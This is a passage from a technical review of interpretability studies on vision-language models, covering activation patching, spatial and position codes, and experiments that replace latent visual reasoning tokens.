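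Each patch replaced the state at the last token. Copying that state from the "here" run into the "usually" run tests whether the image's colour can displace the remembered one, and copying it the other way tests the reverse. The table gives the first layer, counting from 0, at which each patch changed at least half of the answers.

| Model | Number of layers | "Here" into "usually" | "Usually" into "here" |
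|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 32 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 26 | 13 | 25 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 42 | 31 | 40 |

Last-token patching therefore works in VLMs if the layer is late enough for the direction tested. In LLaVA-NeXT, copying states from the "usually" run at any layer before the final one changes fewer than half of the answers, while the reverse patch changes at least half at layer 12.

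The asymmetry was stronger for individual attention heads. Lietzow and colleagues report that patching the most influential heads changed 26.9–74.0% of answers when the state came from the "here" run, but only 0.0–2.6% in the other direction. When they zeroed 8 to 24 heads per model together, 68–96% of answers based on prior knowledge changed, compared with 0.8–7.5% of answers based on the image. They conclude that VLMs answer from the image by default, and that answering from prior knowledge instead depends on a small set of heads.

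A check in Lietzow and colleagues' appendix leaves the second half of that conclusion better supported than the first. They searched for influential heads again, this time keeping the question fixed and changing the picture. Removing the heads found this way changed 1.8–40.6% of image-based answers. They compare this with the 68–96% from the main experiment and conclude that image-based answers are still more robust. In three of the five models, however, the asymmetry reversed, and removing the new heads changed a larger share of image-based answers than of answers based on prior knowledge. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, for example, the shares were 40.6% and 1.4%. A search that varies the question will tend to find heads that respond to the question, so the apparent default depends partly on what the experimenter chose to vary.

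### What a failed patch can rule out

A patch that changes nothing is evidence against a causal role only if it would have changed something had the state mattered. Zhang's pairing fails this condition, so the study leaves open whether the readable answers influence the output. The last-token result of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues meets it, but shows only that, at one layer, the last token's state was not enough to override the image information still available to later layers. The state may still matter at that layer, and the results of Lietzow and colleagues show that the same position can determine the answer at later layers.

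Testing one component at a time can also hide an effect. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Lietzow and colleagues removed 21 heads together and changed 68.4% of the answers based on prior knowledge. For 85.5% of the examples that changed, removing any single head did not change the answer. But *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patched three neighbouring layers of Qwen3-VL-4B together and found the same pattern as in its single-layer results, which the next section describes.

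An experimenter can guard against an uninformative null result by writing down beforehand what each hypothesis predicts for the chosen donor, position and layer. It also helps to include a patch that must change the answer, such as one at the last position of the final layer, taken from a donor that gave a different answer. If that patch changes nothing, the experiment is faulty.

### A task closer to reasoning

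These experiments provide little evidence about visual reasoning as defined here. The POPE questions test recognition, and the blue banana tests whether a model follows the picture or its prior knowledge. The recoloured pictures come from a dataset that also contains 727 size comparisons, which come closer to requiring a model to work out a relation. But when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, agreement fell to 48–54%, close to chance. They suspect that the models match keywords instead of comparing sizes. They also patched only the colour examples, not the size comparisons.

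*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that does require working something out. A picture shows a short slanted line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right, and the task is to pick the dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot. The average answer from 131 human participants fell between the fourth and fifth dots, and five VLMs also answered too low.

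In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a linear probe on the image encoder located the correct dot with an average error of about 0.7 dots, while the model's answers were off by more than four. With the logit lens, the correct digit, "1", was the most probable in layers 35 to 45, with a probability of 0.40–0.50, but by the final layer the distribution centred on "5". Watanabe and colleagues infer that late layers override a correct answer.

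The evidence that the model computes the answer is weak, for much the same reason as with LLaVA's "yes". The lens analysis used a single picture whose correct answer is always "1", so a general preference for that digit in the middle layers would produce the same result. The digit also led in those layers when the researchers began the model's response with "The topmost dot is the", which makes the line irrelevant. The probe doesn't show that the model computes the answer either, because a probe that can read the line's angle can work out the dot from it. Watanabe and colleagues did no patching. They recommend using pictures in which the correct dot lies in the middle of the column. Varying the angle as well would show whether the lens readout changes with the correct answer, and copying states between pictures with different angles would test whether the output depends on the answer in those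 states.

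## How spatial and object information travels through a vision-language model

A VLM's answer changes when researchers copy suitable states at suitable layers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used such patches to follow the identity and location of objects from the image tokens to the last prompt token, where the model produces its answer. The patches show that the answer depends on these states, but it is harder to tell whether the states contain a relation that the model has worked out, such as "left of", or only the locations that a later step compares.

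### Two routes from the image to the answer

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* compared three tasks: recognition (naming a shape or object), localisation (giving an object's place in the picture) and relations (giving its place relative to another object). The researchers drew 400 simple pictures per task, with a shape above, below, left or right of the centre. For relations, a second shape was at the centre. They also used photographs, and for localisation and relations they took the donor states from a mirror image.

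They patched the image tokens, the question's words and the last token separately. Donor and target runs shared a question but had different correct answers, so a successful patch could change the output. That was not possible with Zhang's yes/no pairing. Their restoration score is the normalised effect computed from the probability of the donor's answer, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

One test patched the question words at every layer, so that the image tokens supported one answer and the question words supported another. The table gives the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that matched the one supported by the words.

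| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relations | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | 0% | 89.9% |

Visual information appears to reach the last token through two pathways. In the direct pathway, the last token reads it from the image tokens. In the text-mediated pathway, the question words take it up first, and the last token reads it from them. Patching one layer at a time gave the same division. For relations, the image tokens determined the answer in early layers, the question words in middle layers, and the last token in late layers. For recognition, patching the question words had no effect at any layer.

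Neither patching three neighbouring layers together nor rewording the question changed this division, but listing the possible answers in the prompt moved much of recognition to the text-mediated pathway.

The states of the words in the question also contain information that the model does not normally use. When the researchers replaced the picture with noise and inserted the words' states from a run on the original picture, the model still answered correctly at least 82% of the time on every task, including recognition. With the image tokens intact, those states had almost no influence on recognition.

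When the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the image tokens, accuracy on each task fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. They conclude that the model falls back on the text-mediated pathway. But they neither patched nor blocked special tokens, such as the markers that open a speaker's turn, and these could also have carried the information. Blocking attention from the last token to the question words lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, even on relations, which makes an indirect route like this likely.

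InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen, with lower scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated pathway for localisation on both drawn shapes and photographs. LLaVA's results need more caution, because it answered only 28.5% of the drawn relation questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without the picture. Blocking attention from its question words to the image also reduced its recognition of drawn shapes from 100% to chance, which is hard to reconcile with a direct pathway for that task.

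### When restoring the image tokens stops helping

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked how deep into a model the image tokens still matter. They blurred or darkened pictures, or added noise, until a model that had answered correctly got the answer wrong. Then they ran the model on the degraded picture and replaced all the image tokens at one layer with their states from the clean picture. The repair limit is the layer at which this replacement corrects only half as many answers as it does where the image tokens enter the language model.

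They also did the reverse, restoring the positions after the image and leaving the image tokens degraded. The text crossing is the layer at which this restoration begins to correct half of the answers. The table shows both crossings for MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. Some values are decimals because they are interpolated between layers.

| Model | Layers | Text crossing | Repair limit |
|---|---|---|---|
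| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Idefics3 | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Mistral 3.1 | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

In the layers between the two crossings, either the image tokens or the later positions are usually enough to restore the answer. This is the OR gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, so damaging only the image tokens there would have little effect.

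In five of the models, Bhutani and colleagues could still decode the answer with a linear probe and the logit lens at layers where restoring the image tokens no longer helped, so decodable information had again stopped affecting the output.

The repair limit does not show which pathway a model uses. Bhutani and colleagues' "text tokens" include the last token, so the same curves would appear whether that token read the image directly or through the question words. They also used multiple-choice prompts, a format that shifted recognition towards the text-mediated pathway in Qwen3-VL-4B.

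To predict the repair limit without degraded pictures, they ran each model on clean pictures and replaced the image tokens with those from a plain grey image. They found the layer from which at least half of the image-dependent answers survived the replacement, then added the average gap between that layer and the repair limit in the other six models. On MMBench, this prediction was off by 1.53 layers on average, compared with 3.65 for a prediction that assumed every model reaches its limit at the same relative depth.

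This success is somewhat expected, because the two interventions create almost the same mixture. Putting grey image tokens into a clean run and restoring the text positions in a degraded run both combine an uninformative picture with text states computed from the clean picture. Both measure when the text positions hold enough information for the model to answer. The prediction's accuracy also depends on how the limit is defined. With a cutoff of a quarter instead of half, it did slightly worse than the shared-depth guess on GQA, a second benchmark.

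### A location code on the words for objects

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the information that the text-mediated pathway carries. To see how their mirror swap works, suppose a picture shows a cup to the left of a plate, and the question is "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?"

1. Run the model on the mirror image and save the states of the words "cup" and "plate" after a middle layer.
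2. Run it on the original picture and overwrite those two states with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run and measure the probability of "left".

If this probability is 0.9 on the original, 0.1 on the mirror image and 0.3 after the swap, then

belief shift = (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

These numbers are invented, and the researchers used log probabilities, but the calculation is the same. The belief shift is another form of the normalised effect. Swapping the object words had a strong effect only in a narrow band of middle layers. Image tokens mattered in earlier layers, and the text as a whole mattered more in later ones.

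Kang and colleagues then extracted what they call spatial IDs. They placed objects on a 4 × 4 grid over random backgrounds and recorded the state of each object's word for every cell. Subtracting the object's average state over all the cells removes much of what belongs to the object itself. They averaged the remainder over many objects:

ID(i, j) = average over objects of [state with the object at (i, j) − that object's mean state].

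At the layers where swapping the object words worked, the 16 vectors formed a rough grid. The IDs were much the same when the prompt was only about whether the objects were present, so the model encodes locations in object words even when the question doesn't require them.

To test whether the IDs affect answers, the researchers added an ID for one side of the picture to an object's word and subtracted the ID for the opposite side. This reversed the preferred answer in a median of about 64% of cases across 11 models, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. In Qwen-7B, adding the IDs to object words reversed 72% of answers, while adding them to "left" and "right" in the question reversed 48%. In LLaVA, horizontal IDs did not affect answers about "above" and "below".

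In these interventions, Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the state it modified and subtracted the opposite ID. On a linear grid, opposite IDs point in roughly opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one reinforces the effect of adding the other. The total change could therefore be up to ten times the length of the original state, although Kang and colleagues argue that the subtraction compensates for the scaling. A state this unusual may act through the kind of hidden pathway that Grant and colleagues described.

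The mirror swap is more convincing because it uses natural states, although one of its controls was poorly designed. For this control, the researchers recoloured the picture instead of mirroring it, then again divided by the total change in the answer. Recolouring hardly changes a left/right answer, so the denominator was close to zero and the ratios ranged from about −20 to 20. The raw change in probability would have been a better measure.

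### Codes that point to an object

Other studies ask the model for an object's colour or shape, so it has to find the object and then retrieve that property. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, proposed that Qwen2-VL-7B does this with position IDs, codes that indicate where an object is but not what it looks like. An expanded version by Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) covered seven models and identified attention heads for three stages. Some heads find the positions of objects already mentioned in the prompt, others select the position of the object to describe next, and a later group retrieves that object's features.

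One patching experiment tests whether heads in the selection stage pass on an object's position. In the original run, the image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt reads "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue". The donor run uses the same prompt but swaps the objects, so the answer should still be "blue", but the blue circle is now on the left. If a selection head passes on the position "left", copying its output into the original run should make the model describe the red square again. Patching heads in layers 18 and 19 of Qwen2-VL pushed the output towards "red". Neither run's own answer was "red", so the patch did not simply copy the donor's answer.

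Assouel and colleagues also edited the IDs. They estimated the average head output for each position, then subtracted the original position's average and added the new position's. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, this made the models name the other animal's colour with over 79% success for every model and type of head. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they reported the best combination from a range of edit strengths and numbers of heads.

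Weak position IDs also seem to cause errors. Qwen2-VL-7B described a missing object correctly in 79% of 4 × 4 grids when the objects had varied features, but in only 59% when many objects shared a colour or shape. In the harder trials, Assouel, Campbell and Webb replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with an average state from easier trials that had the same target position, which raised accuracy to 70%.

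### How much the image encoder has already done

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, traced the position information back to its source. They used pictures of three objects in a row or column and asked about the object on a given side of the middle one. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the last token from a donor run had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, if the donor run's answer was the third object, the patch made the model name the third object in the target picture, even though that object's colour was neither run's answer. From layer 23 on, the patch transferred the colour from the donor run. The last token evidently holds an object's place in the order before its colour.

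To find out where the order comes from, Cui and colleagues changed the image tokens. Suppose the target picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the donor picture shows them in the reverse order. They replaced the tokens for the target's red square with those for the donor's red square, and did the same for blue. The colour in each place stayed the same, but the red and blue squares now had states computed for the opposite side of the picture.

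When asked which colour is to the left of green, the model should answer "red" if the swap has no effect and "blue" if the model relies on the order information in the states. Swapping only the tokens covering the squares did not reliably change the answer. Also swapping the strips of background around them changed the answer to "blue", even when the researchers made the swap before the language model's first layer.

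These results conflict with the claim by Assouel and colleagues that position IDs are local to an object's own image tokens. When they swapped the IDs on those tokens alone, the model retrieved the other object's colour. However, they doubled the strength of the edit and applied it across the layers containing the leading feature retrieval heads, while Cui and colleagues copied natural states at one layer at a time. An amplified edit to the object's tokens may be able to override the background even if a natural one cannot.

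Cui and colleagues also tested whether the language model can work out the order of the squares itself. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and took the background tokens from an empty picture. Accuracy on squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B, where guessing would give 33%. Swapping only the squares' states now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. Without the encoder's order information, the language model appears to build a weaker version in its middle layers. In one of the five models, Pixtral-12B, the language model seems to produce most of the order information even when the tokens are not replaced.

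Strengthening the encoder's order information also corrected some mistakes on ordinary photographs. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the reported correction rate was 54.5%, against 13.1% for random directions, but both figures use the best strength for each example. With one strength chosen on separate examples, the edit corrected 10 of 31 horizontal errors and 8 of 21 vertical ones, while random directions corrected 5 and 4.

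### Locations or relations

Most of these experiments cannot distinguish a relation from a location. Mirroring a picture changes both where the cup is and which side of the plate it is on. In the drawn relation task of *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, the second shape is always in the centre, so the location of the first shape gives the answer. In the three-object pictures of Cui and colleagues, the object to the left of the middle one is always the first, so the model could infer its position in the order from the word "left" without finding the middle object.

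The theoretical sketch by Kang and colleagues has a similar gap. It treats the preference for "left" over "right" as a linear function of one object's spatial ID and doesn't mention the other object. That would be enough to answer "Where is the cup?" but not "Is the cup to the left of the plate?"

Their best evidence of a comparison comes from a different question, whether two objects were near or far apart. Moving one object's ID to the right made "far" more likely if the other object was on the left, and less likely if it was on the right. Because the same ID had opposite effects depending on the other object's location, it cannot simply be a stored answer. This suggests that the object words carry locations and that later processing compares them, although the edits were very large, which weakens the evidence.

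Assouel and colleagues tested a question that requires finding the object directly above, below, left or right of another. They took position IDs from the description task and added the one for the correct location, and accuracy improved in the five models that had room to improve. But the researchers had chosen the location, which is the relational part of the task, so the model only had to retrieve the colour there.

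The codes themselves provide some evidence of computation. Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four objects in different corners of a 3 × 3 grid, so that the central cell was sometimes the top left of the group and sometimes the bottom right. In the Qwen models, the last token's states reflected an object's place within the group more than its place in the picture, and such a code has to take the other objects into account. But Cui and colleagues found that the image encoder's output already contains both relative and absolute positions, so the language model may get much of this information from the encoder. The clearest sign that the language model's own layers compute something is that they rebuild the order after the encoder's version has been removed.

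A patch on the word "plate" could separate the two possibilities. In "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?", the model processes "cup" before "plate", so "plate" is the first object word that could hold their left-right relation. Suppose the picture is divided into five columns, and the target shows the cup in column 3 and the plate in column 4, so the answer is "left". The patch copies only the state of "plate" from one of two donors.

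| Donor picture | Donor's answer | Result if the state holds the plate's location | Result if it holds the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in column 5, plate in column 4 | Right | Left | Right |
| Cup in column 1, plate in column 2 | Left | Right | Left |

The second donor is especially useful because both runs answer "left", so a change to "right" cannot come from copying an answer. Such a change would mean the model had compared the plate's new location, column 2, with the cup's old one, column 3. None of these studies reports this experiment. Repeating it layer by layer would show whether the state of "plate" ever changes from encoding a location to encoding a relation. If it never does, the comparison must happen at a later token, probably the last one.

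## Latent visual tokens whose contents can be replaced without losing accuracy

The states discussed so far arise in any VLM while it processes a picture and a question. Since 2025, several groups have trained VLMs to generate additional states as intermediate visual steps, and some developers compare these latent visual tokens to human mental imagery. In 2026, two teams replaced the contents of such tokens with noise, zeros or features of unrelated pictures. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, so the original contents were evidently not necessary for it. However, based on some of the published figures, the tokens still seem to have influenced individual answers.

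### How models generate latent visual tokens

A VLM writes text by selecting each token from its logits and using that token's vector as its next input. It skips this selection for latent tokens.

1. The model writes text until it produces a start marker, a special token that opens a block of latents.
2. It feeds its last hidden state back as the next input, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps, typically 4 to 16.
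3. An end marker closes the block, and the model returns to writing text. From then on it can draw on the latents as well as on the image tokens, which stay in the sequence.

Developers hope that a hidden state can hold visual detail that a word would lose. To train the model, they need target values for the latents. They start from an intermediate image, such as a crop of the relevant object or a maze with the route drawn in, and convert it into vectors called oracle latents. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, give the common form of the training loss:

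loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, z, x) + γ · (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(ẑₖ, z*ₖ)

Here x is the picture and question, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the correct text. The first term rewards the model for predicting that text. In the second term, ẑₖ is the model's own k-th latent, z*ₖ is the matching oracle latent, and ℓ measures the distance between them, as squared error or as one minus their cosine similarity. The weight γ sets how much this term counts. In the first term, z is the set of latents the model conditions on when predicting the text. Most methods use the oracle latents for z during training, but at test time the model has only its own.

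This loss doesn't force the model to use the latents. If the picture is enough to predict the text, the model can reduce the text term by reading the picture and the alignment term by imitating the oracle latents, without using the latents to predict the text. Developers usually follow this stage with another that drops the alignment term and trains only for correct text or correct answers.

### Where the oracle latents come from

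Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Machine Mental Imagery* with a model called Mirage. For a maze task, they drew the correct route on the map with red arrows, then averaged the features of this helper image into four oracle latents. They trained Mirage separately for each task, on about 1,000 examples.

*Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents LVR, which answers general questions about pictures. It is trained on Visual CoT (VisCoT), a set of 438,000 question-answer pairs in which a box marks the part of the picture needed for the answer. The oracle latents are the image tokens inside that box, so LVR learns to reproduce part of its own input.

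Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, worried that a model could memorise the text after the latents instead of learning useful latents. They first trained a model to reason with helper images. A copy of it then generated latents that could draw on the helper image, while the words after them could not. They trained these latents to give key words the same hidden states they had when the model saw the helper image directly. Finally, they trained another copy to produce the same latents without any helper image.

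*Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ILVR, which alternates several blocks of latents with text. For each block, a slowly updated copy of the model selects the eight features of the helper image that best match the reasoning so far. The smaller LanteRn (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) averages the features of a relevant region into a fixed number of latents.

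### Accuracy gains and their baselines

Researchers have tested these models mainly on three sets of questions. V* has 191 questions about small details and relative positions in photographs. BLINK collects perception tasks that are very hard to solve from text alone. The third set is VisCoT questions held out from training.

The models improve on the VLMs they started from, but much of the improvement also appears without latents. In *Latent Visual Reasoning*, LVR scored 81.7% on V*, compared with 78.5% for the original model and 79.1% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The difference from ordinary fine-tuning is about five questions, and LVR's score was the best among three latent lengths. The gap was larger on MMVP, a test of subtle visual differences, at 71.7% against 65.7%.

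*LanteRn* includes a closer comparison, a model trained on the same data with the same markers but with ordinary tokens in place of latents. That model scored 80% on VisCoT, compared with 79% to 81% for the versions with latents and 66% for the original model. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 83% with latents and 82% without.

Even a real advantage over such baselines would not show that the contents of the latent tokens matter. The gain could also come from the extra steps of computation that the tokens provide whatever they contain, or from the changes that training on them makes to the model's weights. Researchers have to examine or replace the contents to find out.

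### Latents that hardly vary between pictures

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and Mirage on its maze task. At each position in the block, the latents were nearly identical across questions, even when the tasks differed. They also became more alike from one step to the next. LVR's latents collapsed by the second step and Monet's by the fifth, while Mirage's varied little at any point. The states of ordinary text and image tokens varied far more.

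This casts doubt on earlier evidence from Yang and colleagues that Mirage's latents carry visual content. They plotted the latents in two dimensions and found a compact cloud close to the image features and far from the text. But a model that produced almost the same vector for every picture would also give a compact cloud, and the cloud's location doesn't show whether the latents distinguish one maze from another. Yang and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models reached nearly 100% on the maze tasks when given the helper image as input. Mirage reached at most 76% on route planning, so its latents evidently did not supply what the helper image does.

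Viveiros and colleagues compared the models' own latents with the oracle latents for 300 VisCoT questions. They measured the average cosine similarity between latents for different questions, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They also checked how often the correct oracle latents were among the ten sets most similar to the model's own. In the table, SFT marks models after supervised fine-tuning and RL marks models after reinforcement learning.

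| Model | Similarity among own latents | Similarity among oracle latents | Correct oracle in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 | 6.9% |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 | 10.0% |
| LanteRn SFT | 0.98 | 0.60 | 6.3% |
| LanteRn RL | 0.97 | 0.60 | 5.7% |
| Monet SFT | 0.91 | 0.96 | 7.0% |
| Monet RL | 0.91 | 0.96 | 7.0% |
| Chance | – | – | 3.3% |

Monet differs from the others because its oracle latents, the targets for the latents it generates, are almost identical to one another. The generated latents can therefore be similar to one another and still match their targets.

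Highly similar latents can still carry information, because a large component that they all share can hide a small one that varies with the picture. Suppose a model's latent is (10, 1) whenever the cup is on the left and (10, −1) whenever it is on the right. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, the same as LanteRn's average, yet a probe that reads the second number would always be right about the cup's position. Subtracting the average latent before comparing would remove the shared component, but both teams compared the raw vectors.

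The last column of the table suggests that the latents retain some picture-specific information. Every model places the correct oracle latents in the top ten more often than chance, and LVR does so three times as often as chance. The signal is weak, but it conflicts with Li and colleagues' conclusion that the latents do not vary meaningfully with the input.

One possible cause of the collapse is that errors build up as the model feeds its own latents back. Viveiros and colleagues tested this in LVR by supplying correct latents for the first few steps. When the first six were correct, the similarity between the seventh latent and its oracle rose from 0.43 to 0.48. But LVR's first latent, which cannot be affected by earlier latent errors, also reached only 0.48, so accumulated errors explain a small part of the gap. *LIFE-VLR* (2026) points to another possible contributor. Monet and a smaller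 version of LVR take their latents from the final layer, whose states had moved away from visual features, as one would expect of a layer that prepares the next word.

Li and colleagues also tested directly what Monet's latents contain. They saved the latents Monet generated for V* questions and wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about other attributes of the same objects. The model answered 23 of the 30 (76.67%) correctly when given the original picture, but did worse than text-only guessing when the latents were its only visual input.

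The high score with the picture shows that the questions were answerable, but the low score without it could have several explanations. A model that has always had image tokens may fail to use latents on their own, even if they contain the answer. The new questions also asked about different attributes, so the model would also score low if the latents held only what the original question required. Training a probe to predict the answer to the original question from the latents would have tested their contents more directly, but would need far more than 30 examples.

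### Replacing the latents

In their main intervention, Li and colleagues replaced every latent in Monet with the same vector, across all positions and questions. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points on V*, a difference of one question. It fell by 1.0 point on HR-Bench-4K, a set of questions about high-resolution images, and by 0.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which covers everyday scenes, charts and text in images.

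They tried more replacements on Mirage. After its second training stage, the model solved 77.0% of the maze problems with its own latents, 77.2% with a fixed vector and 76.2% with random noise with the same mean and spread. When they set the latents close to zero, accuracy dropped to 35.5% because the model began repeating itself. Even near-zero latents did not affect the version from the first training stage.

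Viveiros and colleagues applied four replacements to the four other models. They inserted latents computed from a region of an unrelated picture, set the latents to zero, replaced them with noise, or closed the block immediately so that the model had no latents. The model then wrote the rest of its response from the altered state. The table gives VisCoT accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the effect of supplying the oracle latents.

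| Model | Own latents | Unrelated region | Noise | Zeros | Skipped | Oracle latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn SFT | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn RL | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet SFT | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet RL | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

Monet SFT's accuracy fell to 41% when its latents were replaced with zeros but rose to 78% with no latents. The zeros must therefore have disrupted the model as well as removing information, a known risk of zero ablation. Attention in Monet RL also suggests that zeros are not neutral. The latents normally received 1.9% of the attention from the words just after the block, but 7.1% when they were zeros.

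Results on V* and BLINK were similar. Some replacements hurt accuracy. For example, skipping the latents in ILVR lowered its V* accuracy from 63% to 46%. But for every model and benchmark, at least one replacement left accuracy within two points of normal or raised it.

On GQA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps, Monet SFT's accuracy fell from 70.2% to between 33% and 42% when its latents were replaced with noise or zeros, or removed. With latents from an unrelated region, it still scored 69.8%. The model seems to need latents of the usual kind in that position, but they don't have to belong to the picture being asked about. ILVR's accuracy did not change under any replacement, but this is uninformative because the model generated latents for only 1.1% of the questions.

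Wang and colleagues report a conflicting result in *Monet*. On V* and other tasks similar to the training data, accuracy was lowest when the model generated no latents. Viveiros and colleagues found that removing the latents lowered Monet RL's accuracy on V* (from 82% to 78%) but not on VisCoT, and raised Monet SFT's accuracy on both. Scoring differences may explain part of the conflict. Monet RL sometimes stops before stating a final answer when its latents are altered or removed. Viveiros and colleagues appended a phrase that made it give one, whereas an evaluation that counts these responses as wrong would show a larger loss.

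### Supplying the correct latents

A model might ignore its own latents because they are poor but still benefit from better ones. Replacing them with oracle latents tests this possibility (last column of the VisCoT table). Accuracy rose by at most one point in four of the six versions, by three points in Monet RL and by four in LVR. The two larger gains probably do not come from the visual content, because LVR's accuracy rose five points without any latents and Monet RL's rose two points when zeros replaced its latents.

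Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where a crop of the picture adds little to the image tokens beyond showing where to look. They trained another version of LanteRn with meaningless placeholders in place of the latents, and it scored 79%, the same as the version that received oracle latents. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) likewise observes that latents can be informative but unnecessary when the model can also get the answer directly from the image. But LanteRn did come to rely on oracle latents when Viveiros and colleagues trained it on tasks where the latents supplied something that the picture did not readily provide.

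### What stable accuracy can hide

A single replacement that leaves accuracy unchanged is enough to show that the model doesn't need the latents' contents to reach that accuracy. If latents from an unrelated picture contain nothing about the answer and the model scores as well with them, its score cannot depend on information in its own latents. This holds even if replacing the latents with zeros or noise greatly lowers accuracy, and even if the latents contain small picture-specific differences, because the swap replaces those too.

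Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. The change in accuracy equals the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. If replacing the tokens' contents corrects 10 answers in 100 and makes 10 correct ones wrong, accuracy is unchanged, although at least a fifth of the answers have changed. Changes from one wrong answer to another do not affect accuracy.

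LVR's results show that its latents affect its answers, often for the worse, although Viveiros and colleagues conclude that latents have little or no causal effect on the final answer. On BLINK, LVR scored 68% with its own latents and 76% when they were replaced with zeros, so roughly 20 or more of its 265 answers must have changed. On GQA, its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 83.7% without latents.

The significance tests of Viveiros and colleagues do not settle this. For each model and benchmark, they compared the model's answers to each question with its own latents and with each replacement, then tested whether it did significantly better with its own. In each of the 18 combinations, at least one replacement caused no significant loss of accuracy. The test detects only losses, so it does not count LVR's improvement on BLINK as evidence of dependence. The paper does not report how many answers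 changed, although the test required part of that count.

The test is also weak on small benchmarks. If a replacement made 10 of the 191 V* answers wrong and corrected 4, accuracy would fall by about three points, but the p-value would be 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. VisCoT provides stronger evidence because its 3,000 questions were enough to detect a loss of 2.2 points when ILVR had no latents. But latents from an unrelated region raised ILVR's accuracy by 1.3 points.

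*Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) removed, replaced or shuffled the latents in four models and measured the change in the log probability of the model's own answer, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer. Changing the latents lowered the log probability only slightly, while the same changes to the written reasoning usually lowered it more. However, the experiments left the rest of the response in place. If a model had used its latents to write "the scarf is red", that sentence would still be there after the latents were removed, and the answer would remain just as likely. The experiments of Viveiros and colleagues avoid this problem because the model rewrites its text after its latents are replaced. Letting the model rewrite its text and then measuring the change in log probability on each question would be more informative than either method alone.

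Unchanged accuracy after a replacement also doesn't show that the model normally ignores the latents. It may use them and fall back on the image tokens only when the latents make no sense, much as backup components in language models take over when others are disabled. *Mental Imagery That Matters* adds that latents can still help by allowing extra computation or by redirecting attention to the image.

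These results may not hold for newer models. *VideoLVR* (2026) trains a model to generate latents for the regions of a video that each reasoning step needs. It reports, based on interventions on these latents, that the model benefits from the information in them.

### Describing the intermediate image in words

If latents contribute so little, a model might do better by describing the intermediate image in words. Li and colleagues tested this with CapImagine, which starts from the same VLM and training data as Monet. They had another VLM describe what each intermediate image showed or highlighted, and inserted the descriptions into the written reasoning. They also discarded examples with ambiguous questions or faulty reasoning, leaving 17,000 of the original 125,000.

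To separate the effects of these changes, they trained two more models with a single placeholder token in place of each description, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. They also retrained Monet on the filtered data.

| Model | Training examples | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 125,000 | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| Placeholder | 125,000 | 82.7 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 46.1 |
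| Monet | 17,000 | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | – |
| Placeholder | 17,000 | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
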